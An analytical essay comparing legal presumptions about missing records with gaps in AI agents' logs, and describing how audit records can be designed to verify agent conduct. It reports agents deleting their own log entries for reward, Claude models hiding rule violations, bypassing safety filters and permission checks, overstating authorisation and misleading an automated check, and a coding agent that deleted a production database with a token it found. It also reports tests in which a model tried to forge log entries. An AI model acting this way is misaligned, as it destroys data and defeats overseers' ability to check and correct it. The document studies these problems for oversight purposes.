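The court did hold Medtronic responsible for emails it lost because it imposed some legal holds too late, a few of them more than a year after it removed the old archive. ACEDS's *Why Every Litigator Should Read Staggers v. Medtronic*, an article from an association of electronic-evidence specialists, explains that the court assessed the design of the migration separately from the timing of each hold. The court accepted the design but faulted the late holds, so Medtronic had to pay legal fees and face argument about the loss at trial.

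### Employers without time records

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Anderson et al. v. Mt. Clemens Pottery Co* (1946) concerned a Michigan pottery with about 1,200 workers, who punched time clocks. The company rounded their punch-in times up to the next quarter-hour and their punch-out times down to the last one, and paid them only for the time between. A worker whose time cards covered 8 hours and 56 minutes could be paid for 8 hours. Seven workers and their union sued for the difference under the Fair Labor Standards Act, which requires employers to pay overtime and keep records of hours.

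A lower court had dismissed the claim because the workers could offer only an estimated average of their overtime. The Supreme Court thought that rejecting such estimates would reward employers for keeping bad records, and set a two-step test instead. Workers must first prove that they did work they were not properly paid for, and bring enough evidence to show the amount of that work "as a matter of just and reasonable inference". The employer must then produce evidence of the precise amount, or evidence that the workers' inference is unreasonable. If it produces neither, the court may award damages based on the estimate, even though the result is only approximate.

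An employer cannot avoid paying by showing that it made an honest mistake about which activities counted as work, because it benefited from the work and had a legal duty to record the hours. The Court distinguished the fact of a loss from its size. Once workers prove that the employer underpaid them, the only uncertainty is how much it owes, and the Court saw no injustice in making the employer bear that uncertainty.

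The test gave the workers only part of what they had asked for. The Court refused to treat all the time between punches as work, because people could arrive at any point in a 14-minute window and the clocks did not record what they did next. It also rejected their claim for waiting time. But the workers had proved that they walked to their benches and did tasks such as putting on aprons and greasing their arms, so the Court sent the case back for findings on how long these took. It allowed the lower court to ignore trivial amounts of time.

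This would be a moderate rule for AI agents, because the accuser would still have to prove that something went wrong. It would help a customer who could prove that an agent had made unauthorised payments but could not say how many, though not the client in the dispute over the fourth email, where the question is whether the agent sent it.

### A step missing from a German patient file

Under section 630h(3) of the German Civil Code, if a medical provider has failed to record an essential measure and its result, "it is presumed that he has not taken these measures" (English wording from Altmeyers' *Patient rights act*, a medical reference page). The same presumption applies if the provider has not kept the file for the required period, normally ten years. The section entered the code in 2013, but the courts had already developed most of its principles, according to *Entwurf eines Gesetzes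 zur Änderung des Patientenrechtegesetzes* (Heitmann, Gumnior and colleagues, 2026), a bill from Green members of the German parliament to amend the law.

The wording does not mention intent or negligence, so a doctor who forgot to record a blood test is in the same position as one who left it out on purpose. Either can rebut the presumption by proving that the test took place. A nurse could testify to it, though few people will remember a routine test years later.

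The presumption covers only one part of what the patient must prove. Kern (2014), in *Obrácení důkazního břemene při odpovědnosti za újmu způsobenou chybou při ošetření*, aptly calls the section a simplification of the burden of proof. According to Altmeyers, the patient must still prove that there was an error in treatment and that it caused the injury. If the file has no blood test, the court presumes that nobody did one. It may be obvious whether a competent doctor would have done one, but the court does not automatically presume that the missing test harmed the patient.

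This rule would suit safeguards that an agent must complete and record, such as getting approval before sending a file. Zhao would not report a violation over the lost approval log, but a German court applying the medical rule by analogy could presume that nobody had given approval and require the firm to prove otherwise.

The same rule treats an unrecorded step as one that did not happen, so a missing entry counts against the keeper only when the keeper should have taken that step. It would not support a presumption that an agent took a harmful action missing from its log.

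### Missing surgical notes in Florida

The Supreme Court of Florida's *Public Health Trust of Dade Cty. v. Valcin* (1987) allows a broader presumption. Gregoria Valcin had a sterilization operation at Jackson Memorial Hospital in Miami. A year and a half later, she nearly died from a ruptured ectopic pregnancy, in which the embryo grows outside the womb. She sued, but her only medical expert could not say that the surgeon had departed from acceptable standards. A lower appeals court found that the surgical note in her file lacked the almost stitch-by-stitch description that a proper note contains.

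Under that court's scheme, the hospital first had to prove that nobody had deliberately omitted or lost the record. If it succeeded, the court would presume that the surgeon had been negligent, but the hospital could rebut that presumption. If it failed, the presumption would be conclusive and Valcin would win on liability. The Supreme Court struck down the conclusive presumption because due process requires a chance to rebut and because judges already had other sanctions for deliberate interference with records.

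It kept the rebuttable presumption, but only where essential records are missing or inadequate because of the defendant's negligence. The patient must also first satisfy the court that their absence hinders her from making a basic case. A missing surgical note would not matter much, for instance, if her only complaint was that nobody had warned her of the risks. Once both conditions hold, the hospital must prove by the greater weight of the evidence that the surgeon was not negligent.

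Although they repeatedly refer to the burden of producing evidence, the justices chose the stronger kind of presumption, which shifts the burden of persuasion. The weaker kind would disappear as soon as the surgeon and staff gave their "selective recollections" of the operation, and Valcin would again have no record and only the defendant's testimony.

The court acknowledged that this was a policy choice. It wrote that negligence in keeping records "does not necessarily bear at all" on whether the surgeon was negligent. It wanted hospitals to keep adequate notes, and it wanted to put patients and hospitals on a more equal footing. Supporters of a similar rule for AI agents could make the same argument without claiming that a gap in the record is evidence of misconduct. But they would have to accept, as the Florida court did, that the presumed fact may have no logical connection to the missing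 record.

Florida courts do not apply the *Valcin* presumption to every lost piece of evidence. Carlton Fields' *Appellate Practice Pointer*, a law firm's note, describes a 2005 appeal in which the defendant had destroyed a ladder that had allegedly injured someone. The appeals court held that the trial judge should not have used the presumption, and suggested instructing the jury on an adverse inference instead.

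### The four rules compared

| Rule | Trigger | Fault required | What the court presumes | How the keeper can answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 37(e) | A party loses electronic data that it should have preserved for a lawsuit, and nobody can replace it | Failure to take reasonable steps for curative measures; intent to deprive for a presumption | With intent, that the data was unfavourable; otherwise nothing | Show reasonable steps or another source of the data, or dispute the evidence of intent |
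| *Mt. Clemens* | Time records are inadequate and workers prove unpaid work | None beyond the inadequate records | That the workers' reasonable estimate is correct | Produce the precise hours, or show that the estimate is unreasonable |
| Section 630h(3) | An essential medical step is missing from the file, or the provider has not kept the file | None mentioned in the wording | That the provider did not take the step | Prove that the provider took it |
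| *Valcin* | Essential surgical records are missing or inadequate, which hinders the patient's case | Negligence in making or keeping the records | That the surgeon was negligent | Prove that the surgeon was not negligent |

The three rules that do not require intent all apply where the law already required someone to keep a particular kind of record. The pottery had to record hours, and the doctors and the hospital had to record treatment. Rule 37(e), by contrast, covers any electronic data that might matter in a lawsuit, much of which nobody had to create. A presumption against an agent's operator is therefore easier to justify where a law or contract specifies what the log must contain, as the EU's logging duties may begin to do.

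None of the four rules supports a presumption of disloyalty, and neither do the trust cases on poor records. Florida's rule is the broadest of the four, and it supports a presumption only of negligence.

### One lost hour under each rule

Suppose the firm in Zhao's case moves its agent's log to new storage in April and loses every entry from 2 to 3 p.m. on one day in March. The mail gateway shows that the agent's account sent six emails with attachments in that hour, but not which documents were attached. Before sending each email, the agent had to check the recipient against a list of authorised people and log the check. A client later sues because she believes the agent sent her documents to strangers.

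Under Rule 37(e), much depends on when the client first complained. If she complained in May, the firm probably had no duty in April to preserve the log for her lawsuit, and the court would do nothing about the gap. If she complained in March, the court would examine the migration. The firm might avoid any consequences if it verified the new copy before deleting the old one, as Medtronic did in its migration. If it verified nothing, it might have to let the jury hear about the lost hour, but the court still could not presume that the missing entries were unfavourable.

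Under *Mt. Clemens*, the date of the complaint and the quality of the migration would not matter if the firm had a legal duty to keep the log. The client would first have to prove that the agent had sent at least one of her documents to the wrong person, or her claim would fail. Suppose a stranger returned one of her documents along with the agent's email, and she showed that about half of the agent's attachments on similar afternoons were hers. A court could then estimate that three of the six emails contained her documents, and that estimate would stand unless the firm produced the true number or showed that her comparison was unreasonable.

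A court applying section 630h(3) by analogy would presume that the agent had checked none of the six recipients. The firm could rebut this with an independent record, perhaps from the system that stores the list. The German wording also leaves some room for the firm to argue that a careful migration did not breach its duty to keep the log. The client would still have to prove that the missing checks harmed her. If the gateway showed that all six addresses were on the list, the checks would have made no difference.

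Under *Valcin*, the client would have to show that she could not make her case without the log and that the firm had lost it through negligence. A firm that had migrated its data carefully would therefore face no presumption. If the client showed both, the firm would have to prove that the agent had handled the emails with reasonable care, including in its choice of attachments and recipients. The firm could offer testimony that the agent usually works properly as evidence, but if the jury found it unconvincing, the firm would lose on that point.

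Proof that an employee deleted the hour to defeat the client's lawsuit would matter most under Rule 37(e), because the court could then presume that the entries were unfavourable or even decide the case against the firm. In Florida the firm could still rebut the presumption, though the judge could impose other sanctions and the jury could draw its own conclusions from the deletion. The *Mt. Clemens* estimate and the German presumption would stay the same, because neither depends on why the record is missing.

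## Why do AI agents' records have gaps?

A failed storage migration and a deliberate deletion can leave the same gap in a log, although an American federal court would treat them very differently. An overseer who finds a gap therefore needs to know its cause. A gap is evidence against an agent only if gaps are more common when the agent misbehaves than when it does not. Random storage faults are equally likely in either case, but an agent that removes the entries for its own mistakes makes gaps more common when it misbehaves.

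| Cause | What goes missing | What the gap suggests about the agent's conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody designed a field for the detail | The same detail in every entry | Nothing |
| A crash or failed write | Whatever happened during the fault | Usually nothing, unless the agent's action caused the crash |
| Sampling to save cost | Most events, if the operator keeps a small sample | Nothing, if the software picks events at random |
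| Deletion under a retention or privacy rule | Everything past a set age, or all text of a certain kind | Nothing, if the deletion followed the rule |
| Evidence split among companies | The link between records that do exist | Nothing until someone puts the records together |
| An action outside the logged path | Every action that took that route | Something, if the agent avoided a logged route on purpose |
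| Deliberate omission or deletion by a person | Whatever the person wanted to hide | Something, if the person was hiding what the agent did |
| Deliberate omission or deletion by the agent | Whatever the agent wanted to hide | A great deal, and it casts doubt on the other entries |

Two of these causes, a failed write and an action outside the logged path, are among Zhao's explanations of the fourth email. If a person used the agent's account to send it, the agent's log has no gap, because the agent took no action to record.

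### Details that nobody arranged to record

A log entry can leave out the details needed to check what an agent did. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) give the example of a log that records an agent's call to a database but omits the query and the data returned. They prove that if a rule depends on a field that none of the relevant entries contains, nobody can tell from the log, however many events it lists, whether the agent complied.

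Records often omit failed attempts. In another example, a policy check blocks an agent's email, and the agent changes the content, tries again and gets a person's approval. If the log shows only the email that went out, an auditor cannot tell it from one that passed the check the first time.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a real case of this problem in SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent. Its log comes from the *harness*, the software that passes messages between the model and its tools. SWE-agent's harness accepts one tool call at a time. If the model makes more than one call in a reply, the harness rejects the reply and prompts it for a single call, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. The harness rejected replies in 19 of 28 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, either for this reason or because a call had an invalid argument. Every log looked complete, and the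 researchers noticed the gaps only because they had kept a separate record of the model's messages.

The rejected calls never ran, so these gaps could hide an attempted action but not a completed one. They also aren't evidence against the model, because it did not write the log. In all sixteen agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined, only the harness wrote the record. People who say that an agent keeps its own log usually mean that its developer's software keeps it.

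Developers may omit information innocently, because many logs exist to help programmers fix faults. According to *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), a tool history may show that an agent sent a message without showing which request authorised the recipient or who can retract the message. Someone who disputes the message may need those details even if the programmer does not.

In July 2025, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, sometimes read a file without the customer's audit log showing it. Korman writes in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You* that anyone could cause this by asking Copilot to summarise a file and not link to it. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) specifies that the log had an entry for the conversation, but the entry lacked the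 file's name.

Microsoft completed a fix in August and told Korman it had no plans to disclose the problem. Korman later learned that Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security firm Zenity, had reported it a year earlier. After the fix, Office 365 IT Pros made the same kind of request and found the files listed in the log.

The news site heise online published a report, *AI assistant*, under a headline accusing Copilot of having "falsified" access logs. None of these accounts shows that Copilot was trying to hide anything. The gap depended on how the user worded the request, and Korman first came across it by chance. An overseer who presumed disloyalty from those entries would have blamed the agent for a defect in Microsoft's software.

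### Crashes, sampling and scheduled deletion

Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, measured how many actions go unrecorded when logging software crashes. Theodoro replayed recorded sessions of AI agents through ordinary logging tools at their default settings. An action could leave a trace in the agent's activity log, in the log of the server that received its requests, or in the final state of the database and outgoing mail. In 58 runs without a crash, every action left a trace in at least one of these three places. In another 277 runs of about two minutes each, Theodoro simulated a crash by stopping, for 15 to 45 seconds, the programs that forward the two logs to storage. On average, 6.8% of the actions then left no trace in any of the three.

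The two logs lost many of the same actions. On average, the agent's log was missing 19% of them and the server's log was missing 30%. If the losses had been unrelated, about 5.7% of actions would have been missing from both logs. The actual figure was about 16.8%, because Theodoro stopped both forwarding programs at the same moment, as a power cut or network fault might. When two logs share a point of failure, an action's absence from both is weak evidence that it didn't happen.

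The final state revealed about 60% of the actions missing from both logs, but it could not reveal any that the agent later overwrote or reversed. An agent that corrects an honest error therefore leaves as little trace in the database as one that covers up a violation.

Operators can also create gaps by logging only a sample of events to save money on storage. If the software keeps one event in ten, nine out of ten proper actions will have no entry. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), which describes a system for checking compliance with the EU's AI Act, classifies sampling-only logging as a gap in itself. So far, no well-documented dispute about an agent seems to have depended on sampling.

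The same system compares how long an operator keeps its logs with the six-month minimum in Article 19 of the Act. Suppose an agent covered by this article sends an email in March and the client complains in October. The operator may have lawfully deleted its log entry for the email by then, unless another rule required it to keep the log longer.

A log may deliberately omit information to protect privacy. According to Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365*, Microsoft designed its main audit log to leave out the text of users' requests and Copilot's answers. Investigators can often get the text from separate compliance records, so a gap in one log doesn't always mean the evidence is lost. Keeping everything in one place would create risks, such as developers and auditors gaining access to credentials and private records they do not need (*When Agents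 Act Unwatched*).

### Evidence that no single company holds

A dispute can be hard to settle even when every record is accurate. In *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, Luitel (2026) imagines a customer who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders one anyway. The retailer recorded an order from the customer's account, the agent's provider recorded the instruction not to buy, and the payment service recorded the charge, but nothing links the charge to the instruction. The retailer may even have received a valid access token under a general permission that the customer gave weeks earlier.

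Operators face a similar problem with their own suppliers. Piernot, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, writes that companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, the prompt or the documents the system retrieved. The supplier may since have replaced the model. Nian and colleagues add that people routinely copy agents' output into reports and other systems that strip out the details of how the agent produced it. As a result, an operator may be unable to explain an agent's action even after handing over all its records.

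### Actions outside the logged path

In another of Theodoro's studies, the agent had a tool that could run a script of many operations in one call. The logs recorded the call and the script's text but had no separate entry for each operation. Theodoro predicted that the agent would use this tool for between 5% and 30% of its actions, but the agent used it for 85.6%. Nobody had asked the agent to avoid the logs, and it presumably used scripts just because they are convenient for repetitive work.

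Theodoro also told an agent how the study counted its actions and asked it to make the count too low. The agent then used no scripts in 11 of 23 sessions, compared with one session under the ordinary instructions. This was a weak test, since Theodoro did not tell the agent that the tool was the blind spot. Still, it suggests that heavy use of an unlogged route does not reliably show that an agent intends to hide its actions.

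An agent can also do something it wasn't meant to do without leaving a gap in its records. PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, lost its live database in April 2026. Its founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that a coding agent from Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, ran into a credential problem in a test environment. The agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the database in nine seconds.

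Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gives an account from Railway, which hosted the database. A person deleting it through Railway's dashboard would have had 48 hours to change their mind, but the agent sent its request directly to an older interface that deleted the data at once. The backups, which Crane believed were gone, only looked unavailable, and Railway recovered the data. Leib (2026) also reported the recovery in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*.

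The agent bypassed the dashboard's safeguards, but its action left a record. Crane and Abdelwahab published the same deletion request and agree that the agent sent it, though it is uncertain why. If the older interface had kept no log, PocketOS might have had a missing database and nothing connecting the loss to the agent.

### Deliberate gaps

A person who wants to hide something can exploit an accidental fault. Korman pointed out that an employee planning to start a competing business could have used the Copilot fault to read files undetected. Korman did not report that anyone had done so, and the audit log could not have shown whether anyone had, because malicious and ordinary requests would have left the same incomplete entry.

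People may also have a motive to blame the agent. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, reports that Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, said that when AI companies had claimed a system had slipped out of human control, audit trails later showed it had followed someone's instructions. If those trails had been incomplete, a presumption that the agent was disloyal would have supported the companies' excuse.

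Agents sometimes tamper with their own records. Theodoro cites experiments by Qin and colleagues (2026) in which agents deleted entries from their logs when someone asked them to. They also deleted entries without being asked when doing so raised their reward, the score a system gives an agent for its performance.

Developers have reported related behaviour in system cards, the documents in which they describe their tests of a new model. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, from April 2026, describes early versions of the model that broke rules and then hid what they had done, in fewer than 0.001% of interactions during internal testing.

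Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, describes rare cases in which the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Even more rarely, it started other agents with their permission checks turned off. Together, these cases made up less than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored. Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own. The legal categories of carelessness and disloyalty don't easily cover a model that misstates its authority while serving the user's purpose.

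### What is an agent's own account worth?

After the PocketOS deletion, Crane asked the agent for an explanation. The agent listed the rules it had broken, and Crane published the answer as a confession. Some parts, such as the admission that nobody had asked for a deletion, match other evidence. But no published record can confirm the agent's claim that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. A language model can write a plausible explanation of its earlier behaviour whether or not the explanation is true, so the confession was useful mainly because it gave investigators claims to check.

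An agent's summary can also be false without the agent being dishonest. In one test by Dai and colleagues, a program changed the result of a failed software test to a pass before the result reached the model or the log. A model that then reported success would only have been repeating false information. In 14 runs of another test, the harness added a sentence to the log that the model had never written. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 5 what had happened in those runs, it quoted the invented sentence as the agent's own report every time.

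Reviewers tend to overestimate how well a log supports their conclusions. Dai and colleagues asked three AI models to read agents' logs and name the fault each agent had been working on. The models were right in 91%, 74% and 81% of runs, so the logs were useful. But only 69%, 41% and 48% of the passages they cited rested on anything beyond the agent's own words, and the models overestimated these shares by 18, 55 and 46 percentage points. They were also poor at spotting omissions. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 7 of 14 logs with a missing reply to be unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest logs.

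Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but that reasoning may leave out their motive. *Claude Mythos Preview hides its reasoning*, a blog post by akulakov, describes a case from the April 2026 system card in which the model added something to its work to mislead an automated check. A tool that translates the model's internal activity into words detected this intention, but the written reasoning did not mention it. The tool's output is itself an interpretation, so the case is not conclusive, but it shows why innocent-looking reasoning cannot clear an agent.

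Written reasoning may be less reliable as evidence when it comes from newer models. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at controlling what its written reasoning contains, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

Agents' summaries of their work have become more honest, at least in tests. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) cites Anthropic's June 2026 system card, in which Claude Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries of code 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. Mythos 5.1 was less likely than previous models to claim falsely that it had completed a task, but it was more willing than other recent Claude models to state falsehoods when its instructions called for them and it judged the harm to be low. Those instructions often come from the operator, so an agent's statement that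 supports its operator is not independent evidence.

### How common is each kind of gap?

Nobody has published the share of gaps in working agents' logs that are deliberate, which is the figure an overseer would most want. Dai and colleagues compared 365 unaltered logs with their separate record and found that 33, or 9%, would mislead a reader. Nearly all of those came from SWE-agent, so the rate mostly reflects a fault in one program. Theodoro's 6.8% comes from runs in which the logging software failed every time, so it doesn't measure how often such failures happen in ordinary use.

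Anthropic's misconduct rates have different limits. They measure the share of interactions or outputs that involved misconduct, not the share of gaps that misconduct caused. They include only the behaviour that Anthropic detected, so they leave out any actions a model successfully hid. The rate for Mythos 5.1 also covers workarounds that may not have left a gap in a log. There are no comparable rates for sampling, scheduled deletion, split evidence or deletion by people.

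Innocent gaps are therefore easy to document and reproduce. Agents do sometimes conceal what they did, but this appears rare in the figures Anthropic has released. Concealment could be more common among agents that benefit from a clean log, because the agents in Qin and colleagues' experiments deleted entries without being asked when doing so raised their reward.

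## What records would show that an agent acted properly?

An overseer who cannot find out why a log entry is missing may still settle the dispute using another record. The most useful records are those that would differ if the agent had misbehaved. For the fourth email, the mail gateway and the approval server could provide such records, but the agent's own log could not, however well its operator protects it.

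### Turning a promise into a checkable claim

The firm in Zhao's case states that a person approves every external email. Nobody can test this statement as it stands, because it doesn't specify a policy version, a period or any records. Zhao calls a claim *auditable* when it specifies four things in advance: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that can be obtained and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The idea comes from professional auditing, where accountants check that suitable criteria and evidence exist before they accept an engagement.

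The rewritten claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 met version 3 of the firm's policy. This is narrower than the firm's statement because it leaves out emails without attachments and lets one approval cover several documents for the same recipient.

The auditor reaches one of three verdicts. The claim is *supported* if the evidence shows that the records captured every email the claim covers and that each email met the policy. It is *contradicted* if the records establish even one violation. Otherwise it is *undecidable*, and the auditor names the record that would have settled it.

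### The email case, from State A to State E

Zhao considers the March claim under five states of the evidence. In State A, the auditor has only the agent's configuration. It includes an approval step but lets the agent email any domain, although its task involves only one outside lawyer. That may be a good reason to tighten the permissions, but the configuration doesn't record which emails the agent sent, so the claim is undecidable.

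In State B, three records of one email match. The approval server recorded a person approving the recipient and attachment at 10:02:11 on 4 March, and the gateway delivered the email four seconds later. The agent's log entry refers to the same approval, and the fingerprint that the gateway itself computed for the attachment matches the approved one. This email met the policy, but the firm would have to match every other March delivery in the same way to support the whole claim.

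State C concerns an email to a press address on 6 March. The agent's log shows that someone clicked to confirm it in the chat window. The approval server has no approval for it, and the server's log is complete for the whole period when anyone could have given one. The March claim is therefore contradicted. The click does not count as approval under the firm's policy. The draft standard behind the firm's permission system, called AIMS, likewise states that such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization". The user may still have meant to send the file.

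State D covers the email whose approval log disappeared in the storage migration. An auditor finds no approval in either State C or State D, but the log in State C would contain an approval if someone had given one, while in State D it would be missing either way. Zhao therefore leaves this email undecidable and reports only the record-keeping failure, which the auditor can prove. The repairs also differ, since a firm that loses logs needs better storage, while a firm whose agent sends unapproved files needs a stricter check on sending.

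The fourth email is in state E. We can't tell whether the agent or a person sent it, because people share the agent's account. Zhao recommends that the gateway record which program sends each email in future.

One bad email would disprove the claim that the agent obeyed the policy throughout March, but proving the claim takes evidence about every email. A firm that bears the burden of proof could therefore fail because of one lost hour of records. If the question is only whether the email in State B complied, the firm needs three log entries. The trust courts' practice of dealing with one item at a time would spare the firm from having to prove compliance for the whole month.

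### Why the agent's log cannot settle the question alone

Suppose the agent sends two approved emails and logs both. In a second history, it also sends an unapproved email and leaves it out of the log. The two logs are identical, so any rule based only on the log must give the same verdict in both histories. "Contradicted" would be wrong in the first history, and "supported" would be wrong in the second. A rule that never gives a false verdict must therefore return "undecidable". Zhao calls this the *same-records lemma*.

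The proof uses a simplified model in which the agent and the team running it may omit actions from their records but never invent them, and independent writers such as the gateway accurately record whatever passes through them. Either assumption could fail in practice. If an agent's software invented entries, the log would be even less reliable, and a faulty gateway could produce a false accusation.

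Whoever bears the burden of proof loses in both histories, so the result will be wrong in one of them. If the firm bears it, the firm loses even when its agent sent only the two approved emails, and if the client bears it, the client loses even when the agent sent the unapproved one.

The lemma creates a problem for a rebuttable presumption against an agent. Where the agent's log is the only record, an honest firm has no record with which to rebut the presumption. The firm could offer testimony about how the agent usually behaves, but otherwise the presumption would work much like the conclusive one that the Supreme Court of Florida struck down in *Valcin*. A fair rule would probably apply only where the operator could have arranged for an independent record.

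### Coverage, approval and completeness

Zhao derives from the lemma three conditions that evidence must meet to support a claim that every action complied with a policy like the firm's.

*Coverage* requires evidence that would reveal an unrecorded violation. If the agent could have sent one more unapproved email without changing any independent record, the lemma applies and no sound rule can find the claim supported. A gateway that every external email must pass through would meet the condition. The auditor checks the gateway's log for deliveries missing from the agent's log, which suggest omissions, and the agent's log for entries with no matching delivery, which may describe emails that never left.

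This works only if the agent cannot bypass the gateway. The PocketOS agent bypassed the safeguards in its host's dashboard, and an email agent with access to a file-sharing site could send the same document without using email.

The *approval* condition requires an independent record that a person approved the details that determine the action's effect, here the recipient and the attachment. An approval worded only as "send the summary" would fit an email to the client or to a newspaper. If the agent's own interface is the only source for an approval, the lemma applies again, because the interface could have written the same entry even if no person had approved the action.

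A person could approve every email separately. Zhao warns that this may encourage automation bias, the habit of accepting whatever a machine proposes, and prefers having the person approve a limited batch. An auditor can still check this, but neither method shows what the person understood.

*Completeness* needs separate evidence from *integrity*. A log has integrity if nobody has altered its entries, and it is complete if it has an entry for every event. Financial auditors similarly test whether the recorded events happened and, separately, whether the books include every event.

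Zhao invented the case as a teaching example and has not tested the method on a working agent. The firm's IT department exports the gateway log and its identity team exports the approvals, so these records are independent of the people running the agent but not of the firm. A client suing the firm might reasonably want a record from outside it, such as the recipient's copy of the email.

### How a signed log can verify and still omit an action

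The codes that link each entry in the firm's log to the previous one form a *hash chain*. The code for entry *e*ᵢ is *h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ), where H is a function that turns any text into a short fingerprint. If someone changes entry 2 after the event, its code no longer matches, and neither do the codes that follow.

Suppose the agent sends an unapproved email after entry 2 and never logs it. The software computes the code for entry 3 from entry 2 as usual, so every link is correct. Deleting the newest entries also leaves a shorter but valid chain. A digital signature identifies who vouched for the entries but doesn't reveal either kind of omission. If an outside party keeps a copy of the latest code, an auditor can detect later deletions, but still can't detect the email that was never logged.

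Nian and colleagues grade a log's integrity on four levels: no protection, append-only (nobody can delete or reorder entries), hash-chained and signed. They add that signing an old log protects it only from then on, because someone may have altered it earlier. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents keep a simple log file that a malicious tool can overwrite, so signing would still help. Buyers should be careful with the word "tamper-evident", because *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) defines it as letting an auditor detect gaps as well as changes, and a hash chain alone does not meet that definition.

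Dai and colleagues compared a hash chain with an outside log on aider, a coding agent. They added the hash chain to the record kept by aider's harness, then made the harness falsify that record as it worked. In 14 runs the harness left out a reply from the model, and in the other 14 it added an invented sentence stating that every test had passed. The hash chain flagged none of the 28 runs, while the log kept outside the harness flagged all of them.

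The outside log captured the messages between the harness and the model, as well as the programs that ran and the files that changed. The harness could not avoid either point of capture. Software then checked this log and the harness's record against each other, much as Zhao proposes for the gateway.

For a harder test, the researchers fixed the comparison rules before they produced 84 new runs with GPT-5.5. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarm on the unaltered records. The researchers also gave a model the rules and asked it to add false entries that would escape detection. The model failed in all 65 attempts with newly written text, but all 35 attempts that reused a genuine sentence from the record succeeded until the researchers changed one line of the rules.

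AI reviewers gained little from the outside log. On the main set of runs, access to it changed how often they named the fault correctly by two percentage points or less. An overseer who obtains an independent record should therefore compare it with the agent's log mechanically, rather than only giving it to a reviewer to read.

The message log also failed to reveal falsified test results, because the messages contained the same false result that the model received. The log of running programs, which records the number each program returns to signal success or failure, showed the falsification in all 11 runs where there was a failed test to hide.

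An operator who controls the outside log could also rewrite it. Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's own copies of all 708 calls in the GPT-5.5 runs, and they matched the log exactly. A provider's copy is a promising independent record for other agents too, although it would show only the model's instruction to send an email, not whether the email arrived. All these tests used coding tasks of at most seven minutes, and agents that work for days across many services could be harder to monitor.

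### What each entry has to contain

Nian and colleagues measure a log in two ways. *Action coverage* is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record at all. *Record fidelity* is the average share of the necessary fields that survive for the actions that do appear:

- coverage = recorded relevant actions ÷ all relevant actions
- fidelity = the average, over recorded actions, of (necessary fields recorded ÷ necessary fields)

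If the agent sent all four emails in Zhao's case, its log has a coverage of 3/4. If reconstructing an email requires its recipient, attachment, time and sending account, and the entries give only the time and account, the log's fidelity is 1/2. A log that lists every email but records only "email sent" for each would have perfect coverage and very low fidelity.

Coverage is hard to measure because the denominator includes actions that nobody recorded. An operator can calculate it only with an independent record of what the agent did, or in a test where the researchers already know.

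Nian and colleagues prove that one missing field can make a policy uncheckable, but their proof allows the fields to come from different logs. If the agent's log does not identify the attachment, the gateway's fingerprint identifies it instead.

The paper acknowledges that this is "not a deep result", and it holds only if the policy needs the missing field. If a complete approval log contains no approvals for March, every attachment the agent sent that month broke the policy, regardless of which files they were.

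There is less agreement on whether a log should include reasons. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to record an agent's reasoning, including the plans it rejected. If operators widely adopted this advice, it would be harder for an operator to defend a log without reasons by pointing to custom, as the bank did in the Rockefeller case.

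### Recording an action before it happens

If software logs an action only after it happens, a crash in between can lose the entry. A program can instead intercept each tool call, then check and record it before it runs. Nian and colleagues report tests of Aegis, a program that members of their group built to do this. Aegis records the tool, its full arguments, the time and the decision to allow the call, block it or refer it to a person, and then adds the output.

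Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 consecutive calls, and delayed 99% of them by no more than 23.1 milliseconds. Users would not notice this, because a language model typically takes one to thirty seconds to respond. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. Its main weakness as a source of evidence is that it identifies the program that made a call but not the whole chain of people and agents who asked for it.

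The steps that Nian and colleagues list in the 8.3 milliseconds do not include waiting until the record is safely on disk. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) tested a design that does wait. A checking service sits between the agent and its tools and saves each decision to a hash-chained database before it answers. If it cannot save the decision, it returns an error.

The operator chooses what happens after an error. In *fail-closed* mode, the agent's software blocks the action. In *fail-open* mode, the software allows the action but first writes a *gap marker*, a note that the action ran without a recorded decision. The product Shaw studied uses fail-open mode by default.

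Shaw ran the service 70 times, leaving some runs undisturbed for comparison and injecting faults into the others. The 13 kinds of fault included database crashes, network failures and full storage. Across 155,946 requests, every decision that reached a client was in the database exactly once. In a separate test of 17,810 calls under three of the faults, no action in fail-closed mode ran without a recorded permission.

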